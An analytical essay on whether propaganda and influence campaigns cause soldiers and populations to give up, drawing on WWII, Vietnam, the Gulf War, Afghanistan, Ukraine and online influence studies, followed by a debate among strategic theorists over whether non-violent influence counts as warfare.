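In 1948 the American sociologists Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz published the best-known study of this kind, which used interviews with German prisoners to examine why the German army held together until almost the last weeks of the war. They concluded that Nazi convictions sustained it "only to a very slight extent" (quoted by the historian Stephen Fritz in Library of Social Science's *Great Authors on World War II*, 2016). The primary group mattered more. It consisted of the few men a soldier lived and fought beside, who gave him comradeship and esteem.

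Hosmer (1996), in *Psychological Effects of U.S. Air Operations in Four Wars, 1941-1991*, reports that these groups broke up mostly when the tactical position was hopeless, when artillery and aircraft were devastating the unit, or when the men lacked food and medical care. Allied leaflets did little before that point. Shils and Janowitz found that political appeals had hardly any effect on a soldier whose group was intact, but a safe-conduct pass was useful to a soldier whose group had broken up and who wanted to cross the lines alive.

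In June 1944, the US 1st Infantry Division used a leaflet, now at the Pritzker Military Museum & Library, to ask the men of two German divisions where their promised tanks and heavy guns were. The leaflet said the weapons were stuck without petrol, and it made no political argument. The museum says the campaign had mixed results, though several prisoners mentioned the leaflets when they were captured. A message like this affects a soldier's estimate of his chances, and the missing tanks were evidence that this one was true.

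Fritz disputes the low weight that Shils and Janowitz gave to ideology. An earlier article, also based on interrogations, had listed faith in Hitler among the reasons for German resistance, alongside comradeship, fear and good leadership. Prisoners also had a motive to play down their belief in a defeated regime. According to Library of Social Science's summary of Fritz, the army's leaders promoted the Nazi idea of a national community and partly practised it by opening the officer corps to talent regardless of birth. If he is right, soldiers' loyalty to their comrades and their belief in the regime's promises were partly the same thing, and researchers who treated them as rival explanations would have underestimated the role of belief.

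### Open Arms in Vietnam

The South Vietnamese government's long-running Chieu Hoi ("Open Arms") programme, begun in 1963 at American and British urging, tried to persuade Viet Cong guerrillas and their supporters to change sides by promising them amnesty. Defectors, or "ralliers", spent 45 to 60 days at a reception centre, where they answered questions, attended political lectures and could learn a trade. The army then left them alone for six months.

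Koch (1973), in *The Chieu Hoi Program in South Vietnam, 1963-1971*, puts the total at 194,424 ralliers, with a low of 5,417 in 1964 and a peak of 47,023 in 1969. She had worked on the programme but records many doubts about the figures. American advisers thought only 8,000 to 10,000 of the first 16,000 or so ralliers were genuine. In November 1964 a psychological operations campaign led some 4,000 Viet Cong to surrender in one southern province, but nobody had arranged to house or feed them, and most left within a week. The totals include porters and draft dodgers as well as fighters, and the Viet Cong sent in some false ralliers as infiltrators. The government also set annual targets, which gave officials a reason to overcount.

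Most of the defectors had been weakly attached to the cause. Fewer than 1% were of middle or high rank, according to Hosmer, and by mid-1971 only about 1,200 North Vietnamese army soldiers had defected. In a comparison of 166 defectors reproduced by Koch, those the Viet Cong had forced to join had served a median of 7.5 months before leaving, while volunteers had served 36 months.

*Viet Cong Motivation and Morale* (Carrier and Thomson, 1966) examines why people left the Viet Cong, using interviews and the personnel cards of more than a thousand ralliers. The most common reasons were physical hardship, the needs of a family at home, fear of death, homesickness and a wish to escape criticism and punishment. Surprisingly few gave military defeats as a reason for their own defection. Koch adds that many ralliers still approved of some Viet Cong aims and expected the Viet Cong to win.

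Such a person has decided that his own part in the war demands too much sacrifice, though he still wants the goal and has not concluded that his side will lose. If a guerrilla simply walked away, his own side might shoot him as a deserter or the other side might torture him as an enemy. Chieu Hoi made leaving less dangerous by offering some protection from torture. The bargaining models treat giving up as a choice with known consequences, but these men were unsure what would happen to them, and much of the messaging addressed that uncertainty.

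It is hard to credit the messages for the defections, mainly because defections followed politics and territory so closely. About 1,700 people a month were defecting in May 1963, when a crisis between the government and the country's Buddhists began. By November, when a coup overthrew President Diem, the rate was below 100 a month. Defections peaked in 1969 as the government extended its control of the countryside, after the communists' Tet offensive had failed the year before. More people then lived within reach of a government office, and joining the government's side looked safer.

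Some evidence that the programme worked, though, comes from its enemies. In a captured assessment dated April 1971, a Viet Cong regional headquarters admitted that half the local guerrillas in some districts had defected. It blamed the combination of government propaganda, Chieu Hoi and intelligence work, and mentioned the attraction of a secure life in government areas. According to Koch, no rallier on record returned to the Viet Cong during the Tet offensive, and many fought to defend the centres. Some may have changed their loyalties, but ralliers also knew that the Viet Cong treated rallying as a capital crime.

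### Iraqi prisoners in 1991

The war over Kuwait produced the best-looking numbers for leaflets. The American-led coalition dropped about 29 million of them, and a survey of some 250 Iraqi prisoners afterwards gave these results, which Hosmer reports:

| | Leaflets | Radio | Loudspeakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had received the messages | 98% | 58% | 34% |
| Believed them | 88% | 46% | 18% |
| Said they influenced the decision to surrender or desert | 70% | 34% | 16% |

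*PSYOP in Desert Shield Storm and Urban Freedom*, an account of the campaign, credits the messages with persuading about 44% of the Iraqi army to desert and more than 87,000 men to surrender. But American officials had already credited the air force, as the Los Angeles Times headline *Bombing Caused 200,000 Iraqi Troops to Desert, U.S. Estimates* shows, and the two claims are largely about the same men.

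Hosmer estimates that there were at most 400,000 Iraqi troops in the theatre and that at least 160,000 of them deserted before the ground offensive. Their behaviour after deserting fits poorly with the strong claim about PSYOP. Where leaflets named a destination, they told soldiers to cross the lines into Saudi Arabia, and several thousand did so. The other deserters went home, which no leaflet had suggested. The survey could not include those who went home, and it drew mainly on front-line infantry, where the leaflets had fallen most densely.

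The survey also cannot separate the effect of the leaflets from that of the bombs. The coalition warned six divisions that B-52s would strike them the next day, carried out the strikes, and then dropped another leaflet pointing out that it had kept its word. A soldier who said he believed the leaflets was therefore partly describing his experience of the bombing. Most Iraqi troops also had little faith in their cause or their chances before the first raid, so their will to fight was already weak when the campaign began.

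The messages had some visible effects. A three-man loudspeaker team started a process that ended with 435 men of an isolated battalion surrendering, and a helicopter broadcast induced 1,405 to surrender on Faylaka Island late in the ground war. Invitations worked better than threats, and some of the most effective leaflets said that soldiers who surrendered would be able to eat and wash. These men needed to know whether they could survive surrendering and how to do it, which they could not learn from the bombing.

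### Leaflets and force across three wars

Hosmer compared five periods in the Korean, Vietnam and Gulf wars to find out what distinguished armies that collapsed from those that did not. Leaflets did not account for the difference. The United States and its allies dropped an estimated 50 billion in Vietnam, where no communist main-force unit of any size surrendered as a body. That is an average of about 670 million every seven weeks, the length of the Gulf campaign, compared with nearly 90 million in Korea and 29 million in the Gulf. Most of the Korean leaflets fell in the second half of the war, after mass surrenders had stopped. Hosmer also judged the messages competent in all three wars.

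| Forces and period | Sustained, effective attack | Food | Ground attack to exploit low morale | Mass surrender or desertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Koreans, autumn 1950 | Yes | Short | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese in Korea, spring 1951 | Yes | Short | Yes | Yes |
| North Koreans and Chinese, December 1951 to July 1953 | No | Adequate | No | No |
| Viet Cong and North Vietnamese, 1963–72 | Rarely | Mostly adequate | Rarely | No |
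| Iraqis, early 1991 | Yes | Short | Yes | Yes |

Deaths do not explain the pattern either. American analysts put communist combat deaths in Vietnam at about 850,000, while Hosmer thinks about 10,000 Iraqis died in the Kuwait theatre. The pattern seems to have depended on whether soldiers had time to recover. Most communist units in Vietnam fought perhaps once or twice in six months and then withdrew under the forest canopy, where political officers rebuilt their morale. Three-man cells watched for signs of discouragement, and the families of defectors could lose their rations or jobs. Iraqi conscripts in the open desert were hungry and under attack day and night for 38 days, with no such chance to recover.

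Initial conviction did not guarantee that soldiers would keep fighting. The North Koreans and Chinese who collapsed in 1950 and 1951 included veterans who had entered the war confident of winning.

The table covers only five periods, and its three conditions always appeared or vanished together, so nobody can separate their effects. Because the attackers used leaflets in every period, the comparison cannot show what force would have achieved without them. The US Air Force, which paid for the study, also had reason to welcome its conclusion that sustained air attack breaks armies. Even so, the Vietnamese figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that enough messages will break up an army that is fed, supervised and able to rest.

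### Afghanistan in 2021 and Ukraine in 2022

The Afghan army collapsed with less fighting than its size would suggest. Taliban forces took their first provincial capital on 6 August 2021 and entered Kabul on 15 August, although the United States had spent nearly $90 billion on the country's security forces. *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023), by the American inspector general for Afghan reconstruction (SIGAR), is the fullest official inquiry. It dates the decisive loss of morale to the February 2020 agreement in which the United States promised the Taliban that it would leave.

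"It changed the dynamic in a single night," General Hibatullah Alizai told the inquiry, according to the Washington Examiner's *Afghanistan’s government fell because of these six blunders, watchdog says*. Another general, Sami Sadat, said that the average soldier went into survival mode and became open to offers. The Taliban offered to let troops live and go home if they handed over their weapons, according to The National Interest's *Inspector General Blames Trump’s Taliban Deal for Afghan Collapse*. Each district that accepted made the next one's position worse, and live news reports and Taliban propaganda spread the news before the fighters arrived. A commander had reason enough to take the deal if he expected his neighbours to take it, even if he did not prefer Taliban rule, just as the men on the wall each leave because they think the others will.

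Yet the expectation was well founded. The United States carried out 7,423 air strikes in 2019 but far fewer after the agreement. When the maintenance contractors left in 2021, fewer Afghan aircraft could fly supplies to units, which ran short of ammunition, food and water. These conditions resemble those Hosmer lists for collapse, except that an ally's withdrawal caused them rather than an enemy air campaign. SIGAR had no access to staff at the American defence and state departments, and the former Afghan officers it interviewed had reason to blame Washington for a defeat for which they were partly responsible. The Afghan force was also smaller than the reported 300,000, because its payroll included invented soldiers.

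Six months later Russia invaded Ukraine, and many Western officials expected another quick collapse. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, told senators in March 2022 that he had questioned the Ukrainians' will to fight and had been wrong. Russia had also tried persuasion. On the second day of the invasion President Putin publicly urged the Ukrainian army to overthrow its own government, and in March hackers put out a fake video in which President Zelensky told his soldiers to lay down their arms. The army did neither. It is impossible to say how much of this was stubbornness and how much was a growing expectation of holding out, because the army had early success around Kyiv and foreign weapons were arriving. But no one could have predicted either by counting tanks in January.

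Three years of war changed Ukrainian opinion. In 2022 Gallup found 73% of Ukrainians in favour of fighting until victory and 22% in favour of negotiating an end as soon as possible. By July 2025 the figures were 24% and 69%. Gallup asked much the same question both times, although the later surveys could not reach people under Russian occupation. The shift came after years of casualties, missile attacks and doubts about American help. The army was still fighting, and Ukrainians who wanted talks did not necessarily accept Russia's terms.

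The closest thing to a surrender by message in 2025 came in Turkey's war with the PKK, a Kurdish armed group that had fought the state since 1984. In February its imprisoned founder, Abdullah Öcalan, called on the group to disarm and dissolve, arguing that the denial of Kurdish identity, which had led to its creation, had eased. The PKK declared a ceasefire two days later and announced its dissolution in May, and in July thirty fighters burned their weapons at a ceremony in northern Iraq. Öcalan was asking people who revered him to accept that the armed struggle had served its purpose, which sounds more like a change of aims than a judgment about their chances of winning. But by then the Turkish army had driven most of the fighters out of the country, and the government that held Öcalan prisoner was involved in the talks.

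### RAND's attempt to list the factors

RAND's two 2018 studies, published before the Afghan and Ukrainian surprises, were meant to prevent that sort of error. Each presents a model, one for military units and the other for national leaders. *Structuring Cultural Analyses* describes both models as structured tools that help analysts judge combat effectiveness, so they are closer to checklists than to formulas for the probability of collapse.

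The unit model covers soldiers' own motives, their unit's cohesion, training and leadership, and the support of the state and society behind them. For the national model, McNerney and colleagues combined a literature review and interviews with 15 case studies, several of them involving Korea or Russia. RAND concluded that the numbers of troops and weapons left affect a government's decision to fight on, but that less tangible political and economic variables often decide it. Afghanistan fits that finding, since the army still had its weapons but had lost confidence in the government and its ally. However, it is easier to fit a case to the model after the event. Fifteen cases are too few to establish the separate weight of 15 variables, so an analyst who had assessed every variable for Ukraine in January 2022 would still have had to guess how much each one counted.

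### Influence campaigns without an army

All these campaigns took place during wars. Online influence operations in peacetime are a better test of what messages do on their own, and researchers can sometimes see who received them.

Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) studied the accounts that the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company in St Petersburg, ran on Twitter during the 2016 American election. They linked repeated surveys of nearly 1,500 Americans to the posts that had appeared in their feeds. Just 1% of users received 70% of the exposure, and strong Republicans received most of it. Posts from ordinary news media and politicians far outnumbered the Russian ones. The team found no measurable relationship between exposure and attitudes, polarisation or vote choice, a result that *The Mechanism of Cognitive Warfare* (Pîrlogeanu, 2026) also reports.

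The main confounder is that the people most exposed to the Russian accounts already agreed with the messages. This would tend to make the accounts look more effective than they were, so it cannot easily explain a null result. Sample size is a more serious limit, because fewer than 80,000 votes in three states decided that election, and a survey of this size could not detect such a small shift. The study also covered only one platform and did not examine the effect of the Democratic emails that Russian hackers stole and leaked.

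Christopher Bail and colleagues followed 1,239 American Twitter users over a month in late 2017 and found that interacting with the agency's accounts had no substantial effect on six measures of political attitudes and behaviour. The accounts again drew in mostly people who were already strongly partisan. Such people can be moved to act without changing their minds. In May 2016, for example, the agency used two Facebook pages to summon opposing crowds to an Islamic centre in Houston, and a few dozen people turned up.

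China has put far more sustained pressure on Taiwan than Russia has on American voters. Research by a Taiwanese centre concluded that this pressure has not been very effective, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Assessing “Cognitive Warfare”* (2025). The government set up the centre to deflect Chinese narratives, so the centre had an interest in reporting that the public was holding firm. Experiments with persuasion by AI systems are separate evidence, because the messages and the way people encounter them are different.

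### Does it exhaust people instead?

Pîrlogeanu accepts that most such campaigns fail to persuade and argues that persuasion is the wrong thing to measure. He thinks that the damage lies in worn-out judgement. His account runs as follows:

1. An alarming message sets off the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear, before the reader has taken in what it says. Recordings inside human brains have shown a response to fearful faces after about 74 milliseconds.
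2. Heart rate and blood pressure rise to prepare the body to fight or run. A reader can do neither to a headline, so the arousal lingers.
3. Stress that people cannot control impairs the prefrontal cortex, on which working memory and careful judgement depend.
4. The same threat response captures attention, so people return to the feed that alarmed them.

He suggests that if this goes on long enough, a population's loss of trust and civic life lasts even after the pressure ends.

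Laboratory work supports several of the steps for individuals over seconds or hours. Extending them to a country over years is conjecture. Pîrlogeanu calls the threshold a hypothesis and acknowledges that nobody has tested the sequence on the populations of NATO's eastern flank. The null results on persuasion are not evidence for exhaustion, because one should expect them both if analysts measured the wrong outcome, as he suggests, and if the campaigns did nothing. A proper test would compare heavily exposed people with similar unexposed people on sleep, memory and trust, preferably before and after a campaign.

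His leading example doesn't isolate the effect of messages either. Plauru is a Romanian village across the Danube from a Ukrainian port that Russian drones attacked in 2023. The villagers could do nothing about the danger, and the Romanian government first denied that drones had fallen on its soil, then confirmed finding fragments nearby. The attacks and their own government's mistake gave the villagers good reason to be anxious and to distrust official statements.

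Exhaustion does appear in the record of surrender. Viet Cong ralliers spoke of weariness, and North Vietnamese defectors said they were tired of the war after living with hunger, illness and bombing. Ukrainians have also grown tired. Neither case shows that alarming posts could exhaust people in the same way, or that tired people will give up the particular goal an attacker wants them to abandon. They may want to be left alone and still keep that goal.

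### How often force did the persuading

The wartime cases mostly contradict the view of some writers, as in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Beyond Lethality*, that influence is now the decisive element in war and force plays a supporting role. The armies that collapsed had all come under heavy attack, lost their protection against it, or both. The 4,000 Viet Cong who surrendered in one province in November 1964 are a possible exception, since Koch credits a psychological campaign and mentions no attack, but most of them soon left again. Governments have been no easier to persuade than soldiers. Hosmer finds that in every major American war from 1941 to 1991, the enemy accepted terms only after its forces had suffered serious defeats in the field. In Korea and Vietnam, even fairly modest concessions then required severe escalation or the threat of it. Saddam Hussein lost much of his army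 to desertion and still refused the coalition's terms, apparently because he thought losing a battle was safer for him than a humiliating withdrawal.

The attackers mostly changed what soldiers expected to happen to their side or to themselves. The Afghan units expected to be abandoned, and the Viet Cong ralliers wanted an end to hardship. The Iraqi conscripts already cared little for the war, and the bombing gave them a pressing reason to stop fighting. Messages were most useful to people who already wanted to leave, because they needed to know how to do so without being killed. Öcalan's appeal is the case most likely to have changed what fighters wanted, and it came from the founder of their own movement after four decades of war.

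These cases are also a sample biased towards force, because researchers find surrenders by studying wars, where force is always in use. If a campaign made a nation stop wanting a disputed territory before any army moved, there would be no prisoners to interview, and historians might record it as an ordinary change in public opinion. The studies of online campaigns come closest to looking for such an effect directly, but they cover only a few months of posts on one or two platforms.

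## Does warfare require violence?

Military writers disagree about whether a campaign that took a town purely by changing minds would be warfare. Some define warfare by its purpose, which is to overcome an opponent's will, and accept any means of doing so. Others say warfare requires that somebody use violence or be ready to, however much the losing side gives up.

### Defining warfare by its purpose

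The fullest argument for the broad definition comes from Szafranski, in *A Theory of Information Warfare* (1995). Szafranski reasons roughly as follows:

1. The aim of warfare is to subdue the hostile will of an adversary, which need not involve killing anyone.
2. Lethal and nonlethal acts are alike means to that aim.
3. Attacks on what an adversary knows and believes can achieve it.
4. Such attacks are therefore warfare, even where there is no war.

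He counts an adversary as subdued once it behaves as the attacker intends. The attacker tries to influence the adversary's leaders, either directly or through the people they depend on. Leaders will be less likely to fight, he suggests, if they believe that violence is bad, that they will have no allies, that harsh sanctions will follow, that their industry cannot sustain a long war, or that their forces are unready. Only the first of these beliefs has much to do with what the leaders want. The others concern their chances of success and the consequences of fighting, so this approach mostly works by changing what leaders believe about their situation.

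*Not All Wars Are Violent* (Warren, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Warren, a US Air Force intelligence officer, thinks it unproductive to choose between Clausewitz's definition of war and Sun Tzu's idea of winning without fighting, because each side will act on its own understanding anyway. Whether an adversary is deliberately assaulting the United States or its interests matters more to him than whether the attack is physical. If North Korean soldiers had stormed the headquarters of Sony Pictures, he writes, nobody would have doubted that a state of war existed. In 2014 North Korean hackers attacked the company's computers instead, over a film that mocked their leader. The attack cost Sony millions and led it to cancel the planned release in cinemas.

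This comparison helps Warren's argument less than he thinks. People would have called the storming of a film studio war because soldiers with rifles might have shot someone, and the hacking itself carried no such risk. The hackers had also warned of attacks on cinemas that showed the film, and the big American chains then dropped it, so fear of violence played a part in the result.

### Defining warfare by its means

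Thomas Rid, a political scientist then at King's College London, defended a narrow definition in a 2012 article called "Cyber War Will Not Take Place". His colleague John Stone disagreed with it, and Stone (2013), in *Cyber War Will Take Place!*, sets out the three tests that Rid applied to any supposed act of war:

- It must be lethal, or potentially lethal, for at least some people on at least one side.
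- It must be instrumental, meaning that the attacker uses it to compel the enemy to do something.
- It must be political in motive. Rid adds that people must be able to attribute the act and its political purpose to one side at some point in the confrontation.

Rid found no computer attack that passed all three, and he classed the known cases as sabotage, espionage or subversion.

Stone objects to the requirement that acts of war be lethal. Clausewitz called war an act of *Gewalt*, a German word that can mean either force or violence. Stone argues that he meant physical force, the capacity to cause physical change. Force may produce violence, which may break things without killing anyone. His example is two American air raids in 1943 on Schweinfurt, the Bavarian town that made most of Germany's ball bearings. The first raid killed 203 people on the ground and the second killed 276, but the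 targets were the factories. Stone argues that if war had to be lethal, the raids would not have been acts of war.

That doesn't follow from what Rid wrote. Rid asked whether an act could kill, and the raids killed 479 people, whatever the crews were aiming at. To support his point, Stone needs a case in which an attacker breaks things without endangering anyone, and computer attacks may be one. He compares them to a stiletto, a thin dagger that turns a gentle push into a deep wound. A few keystrokes can likewise set off a very violent chain of events in a power station.

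In *More Attacks, Less Violence*, Rid (2013) replied that computer code carries no explosive charge. It can only turn a machine's own energy against that machine, and it can affect a human body only through such a machine. He also thought that the spread of computer attacks was making sabotage and espionage less violent.

The two men are much closer on messages. Stone still requires physical force with violent effects, and a leaflet that persuades a soldier to go home has no violent effects. The stiletto comparison does not extend to a speaker whose words lead a crowd to burn down a barracks, because the crowd has to decide to light the fire, while a stiletto works without its victim's cooperation. Even if the comparison did extend that far, it would not cover a garrison that is persuaded to go home, since no violence results.

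Samuel Žilinčík, of the Royal Danish Defence College, bases his case for the narrow view on strategic theory, the tradition that descends from Clausewitz. In *Cognitive warfare: Some sceptical observations from general strategic theory and affective science*, Žilinčík (2026) argues that a conflict becomes war only when both sides use violence or are resolved to use it. He defines warfare as "the actual conduct of war", so it cannot exist without violence on both sides. Non-violent acts can belong to a war if they accompany the fighting. Outside a war, he calls hostile messaging attempted subversion, because subversion means creating or deepening conflicts within a society, and messages may fail to do that.

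Žilinčík defines violence as physically harming people, which is narrower than Stone's definition. He rejects the suggestion that anything with harmful consequences is violence, because gossip and a shortage of drinking water would then qualify.

Frank Hoffman, whose assessment of cognitive warfare the Irregular Warfare Initiative republished, objects that "subversion" leaves out too much. Chinese and Russian officers also plan to influence enemy commanders and troops during a war, which is not subversion. But Žilinčík already counts such acts as part of warfare because they take place during a war. Hoffman concedes that if adversaries manipulated only civilian audiences, there would be a strong argument that the word "warfare" over-militarises the problem. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about campaigns that military organisations run in peacetime.

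### Whether a common aim is enough

Szafranski's argument depends most on the inference that methods with the same aim belong to the same category. Suppose a farmer wants his neighbour's field. He can buy it, win it in court, persuade the neighbour to give up farming, or drive him off with a shotgun. Each method has the same aim and may succeed, but that doesn't make buying the field a form of armed robbery.

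Grouping acts by their aim is sometimes useful. A commander choosing between leaflets and shells needs to compare how well each would empty a trench. But someone deciding when a state may kill people needs to group acts by what they do to the victims. *Defining Cognitive Warfare* describes the same choice, between the means of influence and the intended effect, and finds that writers on cognitive warfare have mostly chosen the effect. That suits a planner better than a legislator, who has to say which acts are permissible and who may carry them out.

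Žilinčík answers the argument from shared aims by pointing to other differences between violent and non-violent means. He accepts that non-violent means could, in the abstract, bring about a conquest or a change of regime. But organised violence works faster and gives unmatched control over most situations. Ukraine's government could not have saved itself from the Russian columns of February 2022 without it. Speed seems a poor dividing line, since a blockade may take years to starve a city but is still warfare. Control is a better one, because a shell destroys a gun whatever the gunner believes, while a leaflet has no effect until someone reads it and decides how to respond. Coercion also works through the target's decision, but someone has to be able to carry out the threat, so a definition based on violence can easily include it.

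Szafranski's claim that warfare always aims to subdue a hostile will is doubtful too. An attacker who means to exterminate a people, or to drive them out of a valley, may not care what they want. An attacker can also capture a town by killing every defender, even if none of them loses the will to fight.

The word "hostile" is more problematic, since the attacker calls the garrison hostile for wanting to keep its own town. Szafranski defines the adversary as "anyone uncooperative with the aims of the leader", and he includes the leader's own citizens, among them "the faint of heart". He cites Nazi Germany's propaganda as information warfare by a government against its own people. By this definition, a government that lies to its voters about an unpopular policy is at war with them, so the definition gives legislators very little help in distinguishing enemies from critics.

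### What attacks on belief can do

Szafranski's argument also requires that attacks on knowledge and belief can subdue an opponent's will. The historical record supports this only modestly, since nearly all the armies that collapsed were under attack or newly abandoned. But his argument doesn't require such attacks to succeed often. A failed campaign of lies might still be an act of war, just as firing a shell is an act of war even if it misses. The weak record of influence operations is a reason to worry less about them, but it doesn't settle whether they are warfare.

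Žilinčík's doubts go further than the success rate. Writers on cognitive warfare, he argues, mostly assume that changing what people think will change what they do, and have no account of how. In his reading of the psychology of emotion, a thought leads to action only when the person also wants something to change, and emotions supply most of that wanting. Different emotions push in different directions:

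- Fear draws attention to danger, makes people pessimistic about risk and sends them looking for safety, whether by fleeing, freezing or fighting.
- Anger makes people hold others responsible for what has gone wrong, think less deeply and judge risks optimistically.
- Humiliation makes them seek revenge.
- Pride keeps them working towards a distant goal despite the cost.

In terms of the bargaining model, a frightened garrison tends to overestimate the attacker's chance of winning, while an angry one tends to underestimate it. The same photograph of a shelled street can frighten or anger the defenders, so an attacker who knows only that it will "influence cognition" doesn't know whether they will flee or fight. Žilinčík thinks Ukraine shows how a shared emotion can protect a society, because national pride kept fear from eroding the will to resist.

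He also distinguishes between mental effects by how long they take. Attention can shift in seconds, while a belief may take years to form. He cites research which found that even authoritarian governments, with their tight control of the media, struggled to change certain beliefs, though they could easily redirect people's attention. Szafranski, by contrast, writes of attacking everything an enemy takes to be true as though it were a single target.

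This should make people less confident when they compare messages to weapons, though it doesn't prove that messages cannot be warfare. Nobody can yet predict how a rumour will affect a town's defenders as confidently as an artillery officer can predict roughly what a shell will do to its walls.

### Warfare without war

Szafranski separates warfare from war to argue that because these acts subdue the will, they are warfare. He notes that in the United States Congress declares war, and he is right that presidents have often fought without a declaration, as in Korea and Vietnam. He then claims that warfare does not require a condition widely recognised as a state of war. The undeclared wars do not support this claim, because they lacked only the declaration and many people were killed in them.

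Žilinčík's rule that warfare is the conduct of war ties the two words together, but it settles the question by definition. Szafranski could reply that he is using "warfare" in another sense, as people do when they speak of economic warfare. He may do so, but he can't assume that what people believe about warfare in the old sense, for instance that it calls for soldiers or justifies shooting back, also applies in his.

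### Diplomacy, advertising and the Marshall Plan

Ambassadors try to change what foreign governments want and believe. If warfare includes every nonlethal way of subduing an uncooperative will, an envoy who persuades a reluctant minister to drop a tariff is waging war. The *Arthashastra*, an ancient Indian treatise on statecraft, comes close to this conclusion. *Cyberwar is War* (Calvo, 2014) lists the treatise's four kinds of war, which include *mantrayuddha*, or "war by counsel", the use of diplomacy, mainly by a king too weak to risk a battle. Another kind covers stirring up treachery in the enemy's camp.

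American officials came close to the same position after the Second World War. Armstrong (2025), in *"Cognitive Warfare" fails the cognitive test*, quotes a 1948 memorandum in which the diplomat George Kennan defined political warfare as the use of all a nation's means, "short of war", to achieve its objectives. Kennan's examples ranged from secret support for foreign resistance movements to alliances and the Marshall Plan, which gave Western Europe billions of dollars to rebuild. His definition therefore doesn't distinguish hostile acts from generous ones. But the phrase "short of war" shows that he still separated political warfare from war. James Burnham, an American political theorist, dropped that distinction in 1961 when he called political warfare "a form of war" whose object is to destroy the opponent's will to resist.

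Advertising looks easier to exclude from warfare, because a shampoo company does not regard its customers as enemies, but Szafranski does not exclude it firmly. He writes of "the warfare of business competition", lists hostile businesses beside terrorists among the groups that might attack a country's information systems, and suggests that constant exposure to marketing has made democratic publics harder to manipulate.

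Supporters of the broad view could narrow it in a few ways, none of them quite satisfactory:

- They could require hostile intent, as Armstrong does in his own definition of political warfare. But he also remarks that a cultural programme which seems dull and harmless in Paris could, with the same script, be political warfare in Beijing. An observer would have to know the sender's mind to classify the programme.
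- They could require deception. This would leave out honest broadcasts, which some of the most effective wartime propaganda consisted of, and would bring in a great deal of ordinary politics.
- They could require harm to the target. Warren's phrase about assaulting a nation's interests amounts to this, but a new tariff also harms another nation's interests, often deliberately.

Combining all three would produce a narrower definition, roughly that of hostile, deceptive and damaging influence. But that definition doesn't mention fighting, and it would be hard to say what the word "warfare" added. Žilinčík quotes the military historian Michael Howard, who warned in the 1960s against treating all international relations as an extension of warfare.

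Warren also makes a practical argument, which these difficulties do not undermine. An adversary that believes it is at war will behave accordingly, whatever Western theorists think of its definition. Moscow may regard sanctions as close to war while Washington regards them as an alternative to it, so each can escalate without meaning to. This is a good reason to learn how an adversary uses the word, but Žilinčík denies that it is a reason to adopt the same usage. He points out that Russia planned its 2022 invasion with a broad concept of war in mind and that its army performed poorly at the start.

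### Conquest without a shot

Critics of the narrow view say that it overlooks bloodless conquests. The strength of this objection partly depends on why the conquests were bloodless. In March 1939 Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, threatened to bomb Prague. The threat was credible, since Germany had the bombers to carry it out. The Czechoslovak president gave in, and German troops occupied the city almost without resistance. This was an act of war by Rid's tests, because it was potentially lethal, instrumental, political and openly carried out by Germany. It does not meet Žilinčík's condition, because the Czechoslovak government was not resolved to fight, and historians generally call it an occupation rather than a German-Czechoslovak war.

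Requiring violence on both sides is harder to defend if the attacker strikes first and wins at once. Suppose an air raid killed a whole garrison in its sleep. The garrison used no violence and, being asleep, had not resolved to use any against this enemy. If Žilinčík replied that keeping an army shows a general resolve to fight, almost every pair of states would already meet half of the condition for war.

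Calvo adds the example of Argentina's 1982 invasion of the Falkland Islands, whose planners wanted as little bloodshed as possible so that Britain would have less reason to respond. Landing armed men to take over a territory is force, even if they never shoot. So a narrow definition of warfare can cover a conquest in which nobody fires, as long as the invaders were prepared to shoot.

This definition does leave out a conquest in which no one was ever prepared to use force. If a country gave up a province because its people had stopped wanting it, Rid and Žilinčík would say that something other than war had happened, but they could still consider the loss just as serious. In *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*, the book that grew out of his article, Rid (2013) argues that non-violent confrontation "may rival or even replace violence". He objects to the talk of war partly because it distracts from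 that possibility.

### A campaign that nobody notices

Szafranski and Rid disagree most directly over secrecy. Szafranski holds that a perfect strategic campaign influences an adversary's choices without the adversary ever realising it. Rid argues that attribution is part of what makes an act political, and writes that "History does not know acts of war without eventual attribution". If both are right, a perfect information campaign cannot be an act of war, because the adversary would never notice it and so could not attribute it to anyone.

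Rid's requirement makes good sense for coercion. An attacker who wants a garrison to open the gates has to let the soldiers know that someone wants this and will hurt them if they refuse. A threat doesn't compel any particular action if nobody can connect it to a demand. Calvo argues for a weaker requirement, under which only the target has to get the message and the attacker can deny everything in public. In 2010, during a dispute over a trawler captain detained by Japan, China held back shipments of rare earths, metals that Japanese manufacturers needed. China denied that there was an embargo, and Japan released the captain.

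Manipulation reverses this logic, because it works best on people who don't know that anyone is working on them. A test that suits coercion therefore excludes the most successful manipulation automatically. Stone rejects the requirement even for physical attacks. Clausewitz's definition of war does not ask anybody to claim responsibility, he argues, and a state could pursue concealed political aims through covert force. If no one has ever done so without being found out, that tells us about the past and not about what war is. (Attacks that nobody ever traced to a state would also be missing from the histories.)

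Late discovery is an awkward case for Rid. Suppose a ten-year campaign ends with a province changing hands, and an archivist finds the plans twenty years later. Either the campaign became an act of war when she found them, or it had been one all along, or it never was one. It would be absurd to say it became one then, since finding the plans cannot change what people did decades earlier. Similarly, a murder by poisoning is still murder if nobody detects it. It seems better to treat attribution as evidence that an act of war occurred, and as something a victim needs before it can respond, than as part of what an act of war is.

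Dropping the requirement of violence helps Szafranski less than it might seem. Lethality still distinguishes Rid's acts of war from a campaign of messages. Szafranski must also accept a kind of warfare designed to look like an ordinary change in public opinion, so anyone who wants to believe in such a campaign can treat the lack of evidence as proof that it was done well.

In *Cognitive Warfare and the Changing Character of Engagement*, Giordano (2026), of the US National Defense University, believes that influence is overtaking force in importance. He also admits that covert and continuous operations make it hard to say when warfare begins or ends, who is responsible, how much a campaign changed behaviour, and what response would be proportionate. These are most of the things a government would want to know before calling something warfare.

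### Five cases

During a war, the two definitions agree more often than their supporters suggest. For each case, the table gives Szafranski's answer and Žilinčík's answers for wartime and peacetime.

| Case | Szafranski | Žilinčík, during a war | Žilinčík, in peacetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaflets during a siege | Warfare | Warfare | Does not arise |
| A forged order to surrender | Warfare | Warfare | Not warfare |
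| A bribed general | Warfare | Warfare | Not warfare |
| True facts broadcast openly | Warfare, if the sender wants to subdue an adversary | Warfare, if part of the war effort | Not warfare |
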